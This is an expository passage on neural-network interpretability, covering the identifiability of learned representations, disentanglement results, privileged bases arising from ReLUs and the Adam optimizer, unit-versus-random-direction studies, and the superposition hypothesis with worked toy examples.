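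In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) proved that if a model's outputs are fixed and the later layers don't stretch or squash distances much, two training runs give nearly the same intermediate-layer representation up to rotation, reflection and shift. They also compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average error was 0.219 of the diameter of the representation after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation with rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. If both runs had put the same features on their axes, reordering should have done nearly as well as rotating. But rotation would fit somewhat better anyway, because it has far more adjustable numbers than a reordering.

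### Disentangled representations

In related work, researchers tried to obtain clean coordinates without labels. They assumed that a few independent quantities, called factors of variation, generate each observation. For pictures of a single object, these might be its size, colour and position. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate or small group of coordinates, so that changing only the object's colour changes only the colour coordinate.

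Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that observations alone cannot single out a disentangled representation. If **z** is a vector of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps turn it into a vector **z**′ that has the same distribution but in which every coordinate depends on every factor. Any process that generates pictures from **z** can equally be described as generating them from **z**′. The pictures alone cannot determine which description is right, and a code that is disentangled under one is entangled under the other.

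The proof builds the map in four steps. The first stretches each factor separately until it is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second stretches it again until it follows a standard bell curve. Points drawn from several independent bell curves of equal width form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. The third step rotates the cloud with a matrix that has no zero entries, so every coordinate becomes a mixture of all the factors, and the fourth undoes the stretching.

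In this example, size and colour are independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. A size of 0.5 and a colour of 0.84 become 0 and 1 on the bell-curve scale. Rotating by 45 degrees gives −0.71 and 0.71, and converting back to the uniform scale gives 0.24 and 0.76. If only the colour rises, from 0.84 to 0.98, both new coordinates change, to about 0.08 and 0.92. Over many pictures, though, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, just like size and colour.

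The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because a learning method's inductive biases might happen to suit real data. These biases are whatever makes the method favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. To test this possibility, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images. All were variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few noisy numbers (here ten) and reconstruct the image from them. The team compared six methods, each of which added a different penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They tried each penalty at six strengths, with 50 random seeds at each strength, and kept the architecture and optimiser fixed.

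The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting could beat an unlucky run with a good one. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings that had scored best on one data set did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time when the team reused them there with a new seed. On a different data set this fell to 59.3%, and with a different disentanglement metric as well, to 54.9%. (The metrics themselves do not always agree, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses.)

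The penalties had an effect, but it was too weak and too dependent on the data to produce clean coordinates reliably. The results also depended on the seed, as one would expect if many differently mixed codes fit about equally well, but the experiment does not show that rotation was the cause. The images were simple, and the coordinates were the means of Gaussian distributions rather than the outputs of ReLU units.

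### Ways around the theorem

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, but this is probably not essential, since Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without independence. The theorem also assumes that the method is given only single observations and that any process may have generated them. These two assumptions matter more, because relaxing either can make the factors recoverable.

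One remedy is to label the factors, which would settle which coordinates are right. Weaker information may also work, such as groups of images that share a factor, successive frames of a video, or the chance to act on the scene. Ordinary class labels are less useful. In the softmax predictor, every training input had a label, but the representation was still determined only up to a linear map.

The other remedy is to restrict how factors may turn into observations. Two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where if one coordinate is extreme, the other must be near the middle. The coordinates are no longer independent, so the rotation is detectable. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to search for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. It fails for Gaussian factors because their cloud is round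 and looks the same after any rotation. The proof of Locatello and colleagues hides the rotation from ICA by bending the square into a round cloud, rotating it, and bending it back. Requiring the process that generates the data to roughly preserve distances generally rules out such bending.

Nelson and colleagues prove that if this assumption holds and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, an autoencoder with perfect reconstruction approximately recovers the factors up to a rotation, which ICA can then undo. They tested this two-step method with an ordinary autoencoder. The scores below measure how close each coordinate comes to encoding only one factor (1 is best). The β-VAE is one of the six methods in the earlier study.

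| Images | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (synthetic) | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

On the three computer-generated sets, ICA made the coordinates much cleaner without retraining the network, so the factors were largely present along directions other than the network's own axes. ICA hardly helped on the real photographs. The scores are also best cases, because the group used the true factors to select among training runs.

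Even a successful result of this kind may not give clean units. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of encoder. The first recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling, so coordinate 1 might be twice factor 3. The second recovers them only up to a linear mixture and a shift. Only the first kind puts one factor on each unit. With ICA, the researcher supplies the rotation after training.

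### Units that apply a nonlinearity

The argument's weak premise is that a mixed network with the same outputs always exists. In the example, the next layer could undo the rotation because no other operation came between them. Real layers usually apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately. With a ReLU after the rotation, an input with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 3 gives h₁ = −1.41, which the ReLU replaces with 0, and h₂ = 2.83, which it leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 2 instead of 1 and 3. Without the rotation, the ReLU would have left both values unchanged.

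The only invertible linear changes that a ReLU layer always allows are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, neither of which mixes units. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. The objection applies directly to the cat-and-car unit, whose layer ends in a ReLU. It is weaker for the vector that a transformer's softmax takes as input, and for other places where the network applies no nonlinearity to individual coordinates.

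Mixed codes are still possible in a ReLU layer. If f₁ and f₂ always lie between 0 and 3, adding an offset of 3 to h₁ keeps it from going negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the next layer can subtract the 3. But the layer then applies no nonlinearity to those features. When a task requires that nonlinearity, the rotations are not all equivalent, and which code the network learns may depend on what it has to compute.

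Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, show one set of conditions under which the axes do matter. They consider a classifier whose inputs depend on non-negative factors with exponential distributions, which are usually small and occasionally large. With as many units as factors, minimising the classification loss alone allows the units to carry any invertible linear mixture of the factors. But each unit must carry exactly one factor if activations cannot be negative, their variance within each class is fixed, and the solution chosen has the smallest average squared activation among those with the lowest loss.

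Two factors that each have mean 1 and variance 1 illustrate the reason. A unit that carries one of them has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that carries 0.8 of one and 0.6 of the other also has variance 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, but its mean is 1.4, so its average squared activation is 1 + 1.4² = 2.96. Mixing raises the average squared activation because the means add up. A negative weight could make the means cancel, but it would also make some activations negative.

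In experiments with ten random seeds, every network recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear map. Individual units came to represent one factor each only when the factors were non-negative and exponentially distributed and the network had a ReLU output. This happened slowly, although weight decay sped it up. Units stayed mixed in networks with a linear output, and also in networks with a ReLU output when the factors lay on a sphere, so the nonlinearity was not enough by itself.

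## What makes the neuron axes special

A layer has a privileged basis if the architecture or the training procedure treats its axes differently from a rotated set. The usual cause is a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, like the ReLU that distorted the rotated two-feature code. That distortion can be impossible to undo. If f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 2, the rotated values h₁ and h₂ are about −0.71 and 2.12. The ReLU sets the negative value to 0, so the next layer receives (0, 2.12). Feature values of 0 and 3, or 1.4 and 1.6, would give the same result, so nothing later in the network can recover the original values.

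Extra units, like offsets, can preserve a rotated code through a ReLU. A second pair of units that compute max(0, −h₁) and max(0, −h₂) keeps the negative parts, and subtracting the second pair from the first gives back h₁ and h₂.

Elhage and colleagues compared toy models with and without a ReLU in the hidden layer. These small networks compress artificial features into a few hidden units and then reconstruct them. Without the ReLU, any rotation of the hidden weights left the model's output unchanged, and the weights of individual units were hard to interpret. With the ReLU, many units each represented a single feature. However, the hidden ReLU isn't useful for this task. When the hidden layer also had offsets, training made them all positive, which kept the units in the range where a ReLU changes nothing.

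They then chose a task that needs the ReLU, computing absolute values. A network with three features and six hidden units learned the formula |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), using one unit for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side. With 100 features and only 40 units, each unit still represented a single feature as long as the features were seldom zero. When the features became sparse, some units represented several features, so a privileged basis does not guarantee that each unit represents only one.

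In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a more general result about tasks that need the nonlinearity. They consider two networks whose activations just before the nonlinearity are related by an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), both at one layer and at the next. A ReLU unit counts as used if some inputs put it above zero and others below, and if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Each used unit in the first network then matches a distinct unit in the second, apart from scale.

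The proof relies on kinks, the points where a used unit switches on as the input changes and the next layer's values change slope. An affine map cannot remove or move such a kink, so the second network must have a unit that switches on for the same inputs. If a task cannot be solved with fewer than *m* used units in a layer of *d*, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the units must match. Real networks are almost never related by an exact affine map, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. The theorem concerns agreement between networks and does not show that each unit represents a single feature, since two networks with the same cat-and-car unit would match perfectly on that axis.

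### Special axes in the residual stream

Some parts of a network have no nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. In a transformer, the residual stream is a running sum that carries information from block to block. Each block reads from it through one matrix and adds its output through another, so rotating the stream and undoing the rotation in those matrices would not change the model's predictions. Inside a multilayer perceptron, a nonlinearity does act on each unit separately. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why the circuits they found in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller when they used these units instead of the coordinates of the perceptron's output.

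Even so, some axes of the residual stream stand out. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features lay along arbitrary directions, each would contribute only about 1/√*d* of its size to each of *d* coordinates, so no coordinate should be so extreme. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in magnitude.

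They also wanted a test that didn't depend on a threshold, so they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If features have random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

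One suspect was layer normalisation, which rescales the stream and in its standard form depends slightly on the axes. They replaced it with a version that does not, and the tails stayed at least as heavy. Another was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which counts against this explanation, but rounding might still matter during training. They therefore trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream:

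| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates the blocks use |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted rotations | Far above 3 | The same coordinates |
| One rotation shared by all blocks | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| A separate rotation for each read and write | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

All three models reached essentially the same loss, so a transformer does not need special axes to perform well. The large values seem to build up when many blocks work in the same coordinates.

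The remaining possible cause was the optimizer, Adam, which turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so rotating the coordinates rotates the step with them. Adam divides the change in each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so the direction of its step depends on the choice of axes. If the first gradient is (10, 1), gradient descent moves the weights along (10, 1), but Adam moves them along (1, 1). If the coordinates were rotated so that the same gradient lay along one axis, Adam would move the weights along that axis only.

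Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not test Adam directly and said that their case against it was not conclusive. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the large coordinates in a model with 12 million parameters. When the model was trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, its residual stream had no privileged basis. This is good evidence for the Adam explanation, though it comes from one small model. The evidence also concerns only the size of activations, and a coordinate may have very large values without representing a nameable feature.

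### An energy cost for mixing

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason factors might end up on separate units. A biological neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. They measured energy as the average squared activation, summed over units, and asked which code uses the least energy when no activation can be negative.

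Suppose that two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A unit that carries only e₁ needs an offset of 1 to stay non-negative. A unit that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can fall to −1.4, so it needs an offset of 1.4. Both have a variance of 1/3, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Their energies, the variance plus the square of the offset, are

1/3 + 1² ≈ 1.33 and 1/3 + 1.4² ≈ 2.29.

Mixing requires a larger offset because independent factors can reach their worst cases at the same time, and the offset has to cover both. Zhou and Klindt's classifier result depends on a similar effect, in which mixing raises a unit's average activation.

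The first theorem of Whittington and colleagues generalises this example. It assumes the factors are independent, with mean zero and the same variance and symmetric range, and that the activations are a linear function of them plus offsets. If the total variance of the units is fixed and no activation is negative, every lowest-energy code has at most one factor on each unit. A second theorem covers a network that receives only linear mixtures of the factors and has to reproduce them exactly. It assumes that the mixing preserves angles and relative lengths, and that the sum of the squared output weights is fixed.

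The published version of the second theorem omitted the condition that the code must be linear, and it is false without that condition. Whittington and colleagues have since corrected it and added a counterexample. The counterexample uses the rotated factors u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, and four units that compute max(0, u), max(0, −u), max(0, v) and max(0, −v). Every unit depends on both e₁ and e₂. The code needs no offset because u and v each have one unit for positive values and one for negative. Its average energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with equally large output weights.

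A clean code of the same kind, with separate units for the positive and negative parts of e₁ and e₂, also has an energy of 2/3, because u² + v² = e₁² + e₂². Like the loss, the energy cost in this example does not change under rotation, so it gives no reason to prefer the clean code.

For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues first trained small linear networks on mixtures of six independent factors, with penalties on negative activations, squared activations and squared weights. The units separated the factors with all three penalties, but stayed mixed if any one was removed. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not separate them. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures. When the team cubed the inputs, only later layers did so, perhaps because the early layers first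 had to undo the cubing. On the Shapes3D images, variational autoencoders with these constraints often scored better than a β-VAE, and adding a ReLU to the β-VAE improved its scores.

Non-negative activity and an energy penalty can produce units that each represent a single factor, but the theory is hard to apply to an ordinary image classifier or language model. Training these networks usually includes weight decay but no explicit penalty on activity. The theory also requires the factors to be independent. In a simulated navigation task, Whittington and colleagues found separate units for places and objects when the objects moved between environments, but the units mixed the two when objects always stayed in the same places.

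Sparse features weaken the energy argument as well. Suppose that "cat" and "car" each have the value 1 in a fraction *p* of pictures and 0 in the rest, independently of each other. A unit that carries 0.8 of one and 0.6 of the other has an average squared activation of

0.64*p* + 0.36*p* + 2 × 0.48*p*² = *p* + 0.96*p*²,

against *p* for a pure unit. If each appears in half of all pictures, mixing costs 48% more energy. If each appears in one picture in a hundred, it costs about 1% more, and if they never appear together, it costs nothing extra. An energy cost would therefore do little to separate cats from cars.

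### Random directions that look meaningful

If a layer's axes are special, its units should be easier to interpret than random directions in the same activation space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made this comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found the held-out images that activated a unit most strongly, and the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with a random direction **v**. They did this for the last layer of features in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

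The rows of images looked about as meaningful for random directions as for individual units. In the digit network, for example, one unit seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information is in the space as a whole and not in individual units. But they judged the images by eye and reported no counts, so the comparison could have missed even a fairly large difference.

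Eight years later, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, made a similar comparison in a language model, reporting counts and adding a further control. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded the final-layer activations at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, such as a shared topic or phrase. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences had high activations or were a random sample.

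| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sample | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real in the sense that random samples seldom had them, but units were no more likely to have them than random directions. The patterns also changed with the collection. In Quora questions, the top sentences for unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, and in novels, they described people taking out documents and other objects. Units averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

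Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and a simple linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. These neighbours differ from one collection to the next. Annotators may also see patterns that aren't there. Top examples from a single collection are therefore weak evidence about what a unit represents, even if they all fit the proposed description.

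### Counting units that match a concept

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) came to a different conclusion from Szegedy and colleagues. Bau and Zhou's team fixed a list of concepts in advance and checked how well each unit located them, instead of looking for patterns in the images that activated the unit most. Their data set, Broden, has labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and most of its images are labelled pixel by pixel.

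For each convolutional unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole data set. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marked every pixel above the threshold. If M is the set of marked pixels and L the set of pixels labelled with a concept, the score is the intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

with both counts added up over all relevant images. A perfect match scores 1. They called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a lenient standard. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and 1,000 pixels show dogs, an overlap of 80 pixels is enough, since 80/1,920 ≈ 0.042. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

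They applied this score to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. After a random rotation of the layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The number fell gradually as the size of the rotation increased. The next layer could undo each rotation, so the network's predictions need not have changed. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports a significant drop in both networks it tests.

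To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues used the 194 units, out of 256, that people had already found interpretable, and asked raters whether each label described the highlighted image patches. The raters accepted 71% of these labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. The method can also miss units whose concepts are not in Broden, but this affects the original and rotated axes equally unless the missing concepts align unusually well with one set of axes.

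The network trained with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations, also had clearly fewer detectors than the original, although it was slightly more accurate (50.5% versus 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. They did not test this, and batch normalisation still treats each unit separately.

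An axis can align with a concept without being monosemantic. If a unit was above the threshold for several concepts, the method kept only the best match, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars could count as a cat detector. The 80% drop shows that units match named concepts much better than random directions do, but it doesn't measure how many other things those units respond to.

### How the findings fit together

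These results are compatible because the studies examined different layers and asked different questions. The BERT activations came from the end of the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on individual coordinates, so it isn't surprising that random directions did as well as units. Bau and colleagues rotated a convolutional layer of AlexNet, where a ReLU acts on each unit.

This does not explain the contrast between Bau and Szegedy, since both studied a version of AlexNet, although in different layers. The difference in their tests is probably more important. A few top images can have something in common even if the direction misses most other examples of it. Bau and colleagues counted all the labelled pixels, so a direction passed only if it detected a fair share of a concept's appearances. Even after the rotation, about a fifth as many concepts had a detector as before, which would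 leave many random directions with convincing rows of images.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) made finer measurements than earlier work, comparing 12 language models from six families. The study matched each unit in one model to the most correlated axis in another, using some of 627 sentences to choose the match and the rest to measure the correlation. It then repeated the procedure with rotated axes. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotation should have made no difference.

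They compared Pythia-160M with the other models and with a second copy trained from a different random start. A full random rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs, from an average of 0.27 with the original axes to 0.25. The two copies of Pythia had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs, so the shared axes do not depend on a shared architecture.

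The original axes also predicted brain activity slightly better than the rotated ones. In two sets of brain scans of people reading the same sentences, rotation lowered the average correlation between a small brain region and its best-matching axis from 0.065 to 0.054 in one set and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both sets. Rotation also weakened matches with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. De Varda and colleagues cite similar findings by Khosla and colleagues for networks that process images and sound.

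The effect is consistent but small. More than 90% of the correlation between models remained after the rotation, so annotators who read ten sentences at a time could hardly have noticed the difference. In almost every comparison, a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original axes. de Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". They also point out that a unit can respond to several unrelated things and still carry more information about one of them than a random direction would. Special axes and polysemantic units can exist in the same layer, as in the ReLU layer that contains the cat-and-car unit.

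## Superposition: sharing units when there are more features than room

An energy cost does little to keep cats and cars on separate units, because they seldom appear in the same picture. The superposition hypothesis goes further and gives a reason to put them on the same unit, which is that the layer has too few units for all the features that would be useful. The argument has three premises:

1. More features would help to lower the loss than the layer has units.
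2. Any given feature is absent from most inputs, so two given features are rarely present together.
3. A later nonlinearity can remove small amounts of interference.

If all three hold, a network can reach a lower loss by storing extra features along overlapping directions than by leaving them out. Because there are then more feature directions than units, some units must represent several features.

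The first two premises are plausible for language models. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned in fewer than one in a million tokens. A layer with a few thousand units has too few to represent each such person with a separate unit, and two of these people will hardly ever appear in the same sentence. The third premise depends on how the network reads its features, and this is easiest to see in a very small case.

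### Two features in one unit

Shi and colleagues work through an example with two independent features, f₁ and f₂. Each is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The layer has only one unit, whose value is h = f₁ − f₂. The next layer reads the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h).

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Probability if *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
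| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9025 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0475 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |

The readings are wrong only when both features are present. Each reading is then off by 1, so the expected squared error is 2*p*² = 0.005. If the unit carried only f₁ and the next layer treated f₂ as always absent, the error would be *p* = 0.05, ten times as large.

The ReLU in the next layer is essential. With it, the readings explain a fraction 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when *p* = 0.05. The best linear decoder explains only 50%, however rare the features are, because the other feature always contributes half of the variance of h.

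Treating f₂ as always absent is a slightly unfair baseline, as Shi and colleagues note. A network that drops a feature can still guess its mean, which lowers the error to *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.0475. This hardly matters for rare features but does for common ones. Sharing beats the cruder baseline whenever *p* is below 1/2, and beats the fairer one only when *p* is below 1/3. (If the ReLU readings may also include a small offset, so that they hedge when h is 0, the limit goes back to 1/2.)

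The unit in this example has no ReLU of its own, since it has to take negative values. A researcher who collected the inputs that activate it most strongly would find only the first feature and might conclude that the unit represents only that feature.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

With three features and two units, the best arrangement is three directions 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red is represented by the direction (1, 0), green by (−0.5, 0.87) and blue by (−0.5, −0.87). For pure red, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so red is recovered exactly. If red and green are both present at full strength, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU leaves only red and green, each at half strength.

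The scheme fails when all three colours are present. White, with all three at full strength, lands on (0, 0), the same point as black. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). No decoder can tell the mixtures in each pair apart, because they produce identical activations in the layer. If at most two colours are present at a time, every mixture has its own point.

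More generally, let **w**ᵢ be the direction of feature *i*. For *d* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, with *d* larger than *m*,

Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)² ≥ *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. To prove this, put all the dot products in a *d*-by-*d* table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to *d*, and at most *m* of them are nonzero. The squared entries of the table add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the *m* eigenvalues are equal and is then *d*²/*m*. Subtracting *d* for the diagonal gives the bound. The three colours reach it exactly. They have six ordered pairs with a squared overlap of 0.25 each, which makes 1.5, and 3 × (3 − 2)/2 is also 1.5.

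If the directions reach the bound, their squared overlap, averaged over all pairs, is less than 1/*m*, however many features there are. In a layer of 4,096 units, a typical overlap can therefore be as small as 1/64, or about 0.016. The number of features present at the same time matters more, because their small overlaps add up.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many features can be present at once if each is either on or off. Their decoder takes the dot product with each feature direction, adds a small negative offset and applies a ReLU. For example, an offset of −0.2 turns readings of 1 and 0.2 into 0.8 and 0, which removes the interference, and multiplying by 1.25 then restores the true signal. If the directions are evenly spread and their overlaps are small, the decoder almost always identifies the right features when the number present is, on average, at most on the order of *m*/log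 *d*. Guaranteeing this for every possible combination lowers the number to the order of √*m*, even when the directions all overlap equally. These results show that good arrangements exist, but not that training finds them.

Superposition doesn't allow an unlimited number of features. If each feature keeps a fixed probability of being present, adding features also raises the number present at once. Elhage and colleagues apply a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Under this bound, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of units, though the ratio of features to units can be higher when features are sparser.

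### What training does in the toy model

To find out whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features. Each feature value is zero with a set probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses the vector **x** of *d* feature values into *m* units, **h** = W**x**, and reconstructs it as

**x**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**).

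The columns of W are the feature directions. The loss is

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

averaged over inputs, where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much feature *i* would matter to a real task.

When features are very sparse, most inputs that contain anything contain just one feature. If feature *i* alone is present with value 1, the loss is

Iᵢ (1 − max(0, |**w**ᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ max(0, **w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ + bⱼ)²,

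where the sum runs over all the other features *j*. The first term falls when the network represents feature *i* more fully. The second is interference. A negative dot product costs nothing here because of the ReLU, and a negative offset can cancel a small positive one. In a linear network, interference costs (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)² whatever its sign, and it is never worthwhile to represent more features than there are units.

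With five features of different importance and two units, the result depended on sparsity:

- When no feature was ever zero, the two most important features had orthogonal directions and the network dropped the other three.
- When features were zero 80% of the time, the four most important formed two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the network dropped the fifth.
- When features were zero 90% of the time, all five had directions, arranged as a pentagon.

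In a network with 20 features and five units, the less important features began sharing units first, and the most important ones did so only when sparsity was high.

The team then mapped the smallest case, with two features and one unit. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.01. Each feature could have the unit to itself, share it, or go unrepresented, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp.

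The on-off example shows where such boundaries come from. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance *I*. Dropping the second feature gives an expected loss of *Ip*, and sharing gives (1 + *I*)*p*², so sharing is better when *p* is below *I*/(1 + *I*). This limit is 0.5 for equally important features and about 0.09 if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first. An unimportant feature is therefore worth including only if it and its partner are both rare.

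Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results. One of them, Tom McGrath, also solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without offsets and found a further outcome, in which both features have a weight of about 0.71 and the network outputs their average as its estimate of each. This happens when both features are important and usually present, so a unit can mix two features even without sparsity. The missing offset probably makes this outcome look better than it is. If both features are always present and equally important, averaging them gives a total error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one and outputting 0 for it. With an offset, the network could instead output the dropped feature's mean, which would also give an error of exactly 1/12.

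### Clean and mixed units in the same layer

The hidden units in these networks are linear, so their axes are not special. The version with a ReLU in the hidden layer is more informative about individual units. Elhage and colleagues trained it with five hidden units and ten features of decreasing importance. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

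| Probability that a feature is present | Features with their own unit | Features that share units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | None |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3, on two units |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5, on three units |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6, on four units |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | None | 8, on five units |
| 0.04 or less | None | 10, each on a pair of units |

Over much of this range, clean and mixed units coexist in the same layer. In the sparsest case, the ten features match the ten possible pairs of five units. If each feature uses a different pair, every unit responds to four features.

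The networks that computed absolute values are a better guide, because that task needs the hidden ReLU. Their units became mixed gradually as features became rarer. When each feature was present 30% of the time, all 40 units were clean. At 10%, a few were slightly mixed, and at 3%, a small number were highly mixed and carried features of low importance. The units for the most important features tended to stay clean until the rate fell to 0.1%, when all units were highly mixed.

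Many of the partly mixed units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a unit's strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues note that units in real language models often show this pattern too.

These networks also had to compute with features that share units, which is harder than storing them. Elhage and colleagues found that in some pairs of features sharing a unit, one feature interferes strongly with the other but receives little interference in return. Suppose a unit has input weights 2 and −1/2 for features *a* and *b*, and output weights 1/2 and 2. If *a* is 1, the unit's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the output for |*a*| but also a false 4 to the output for |*b*|. If *b* is −1, the activation is 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to the output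 for |*b*| and only 1/4 to the output for |*a*|. A second unit pushes the output for |*b*| far below zero whenever *a* would add a large false value to it, and the final ReLU sets the result to zero.

In this arrangement, the second unit would puzzle a researcher who studied it alone, because it cancels an error that another mixed unit causes.

### Capacity as a budget

In larger toy networks, with 400 features and 30 units, Elhage and colleagues noticed that features tended to take up particular fractions of a dimension, such as 1/2. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, developed a theory of how a network divides its dimensions among features. They define the capacity of feature *i* as

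Cᵢ = (**w**ᵢ · **w**ᵢ)² / Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features *j*, including *i* itself. Capacity is 1 if a feature's direction is orthogonal to all the others, and it falls as other directions overlap with it. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each of the three colours has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. All the capacities in a layer of *m* units add up to at most *m*.

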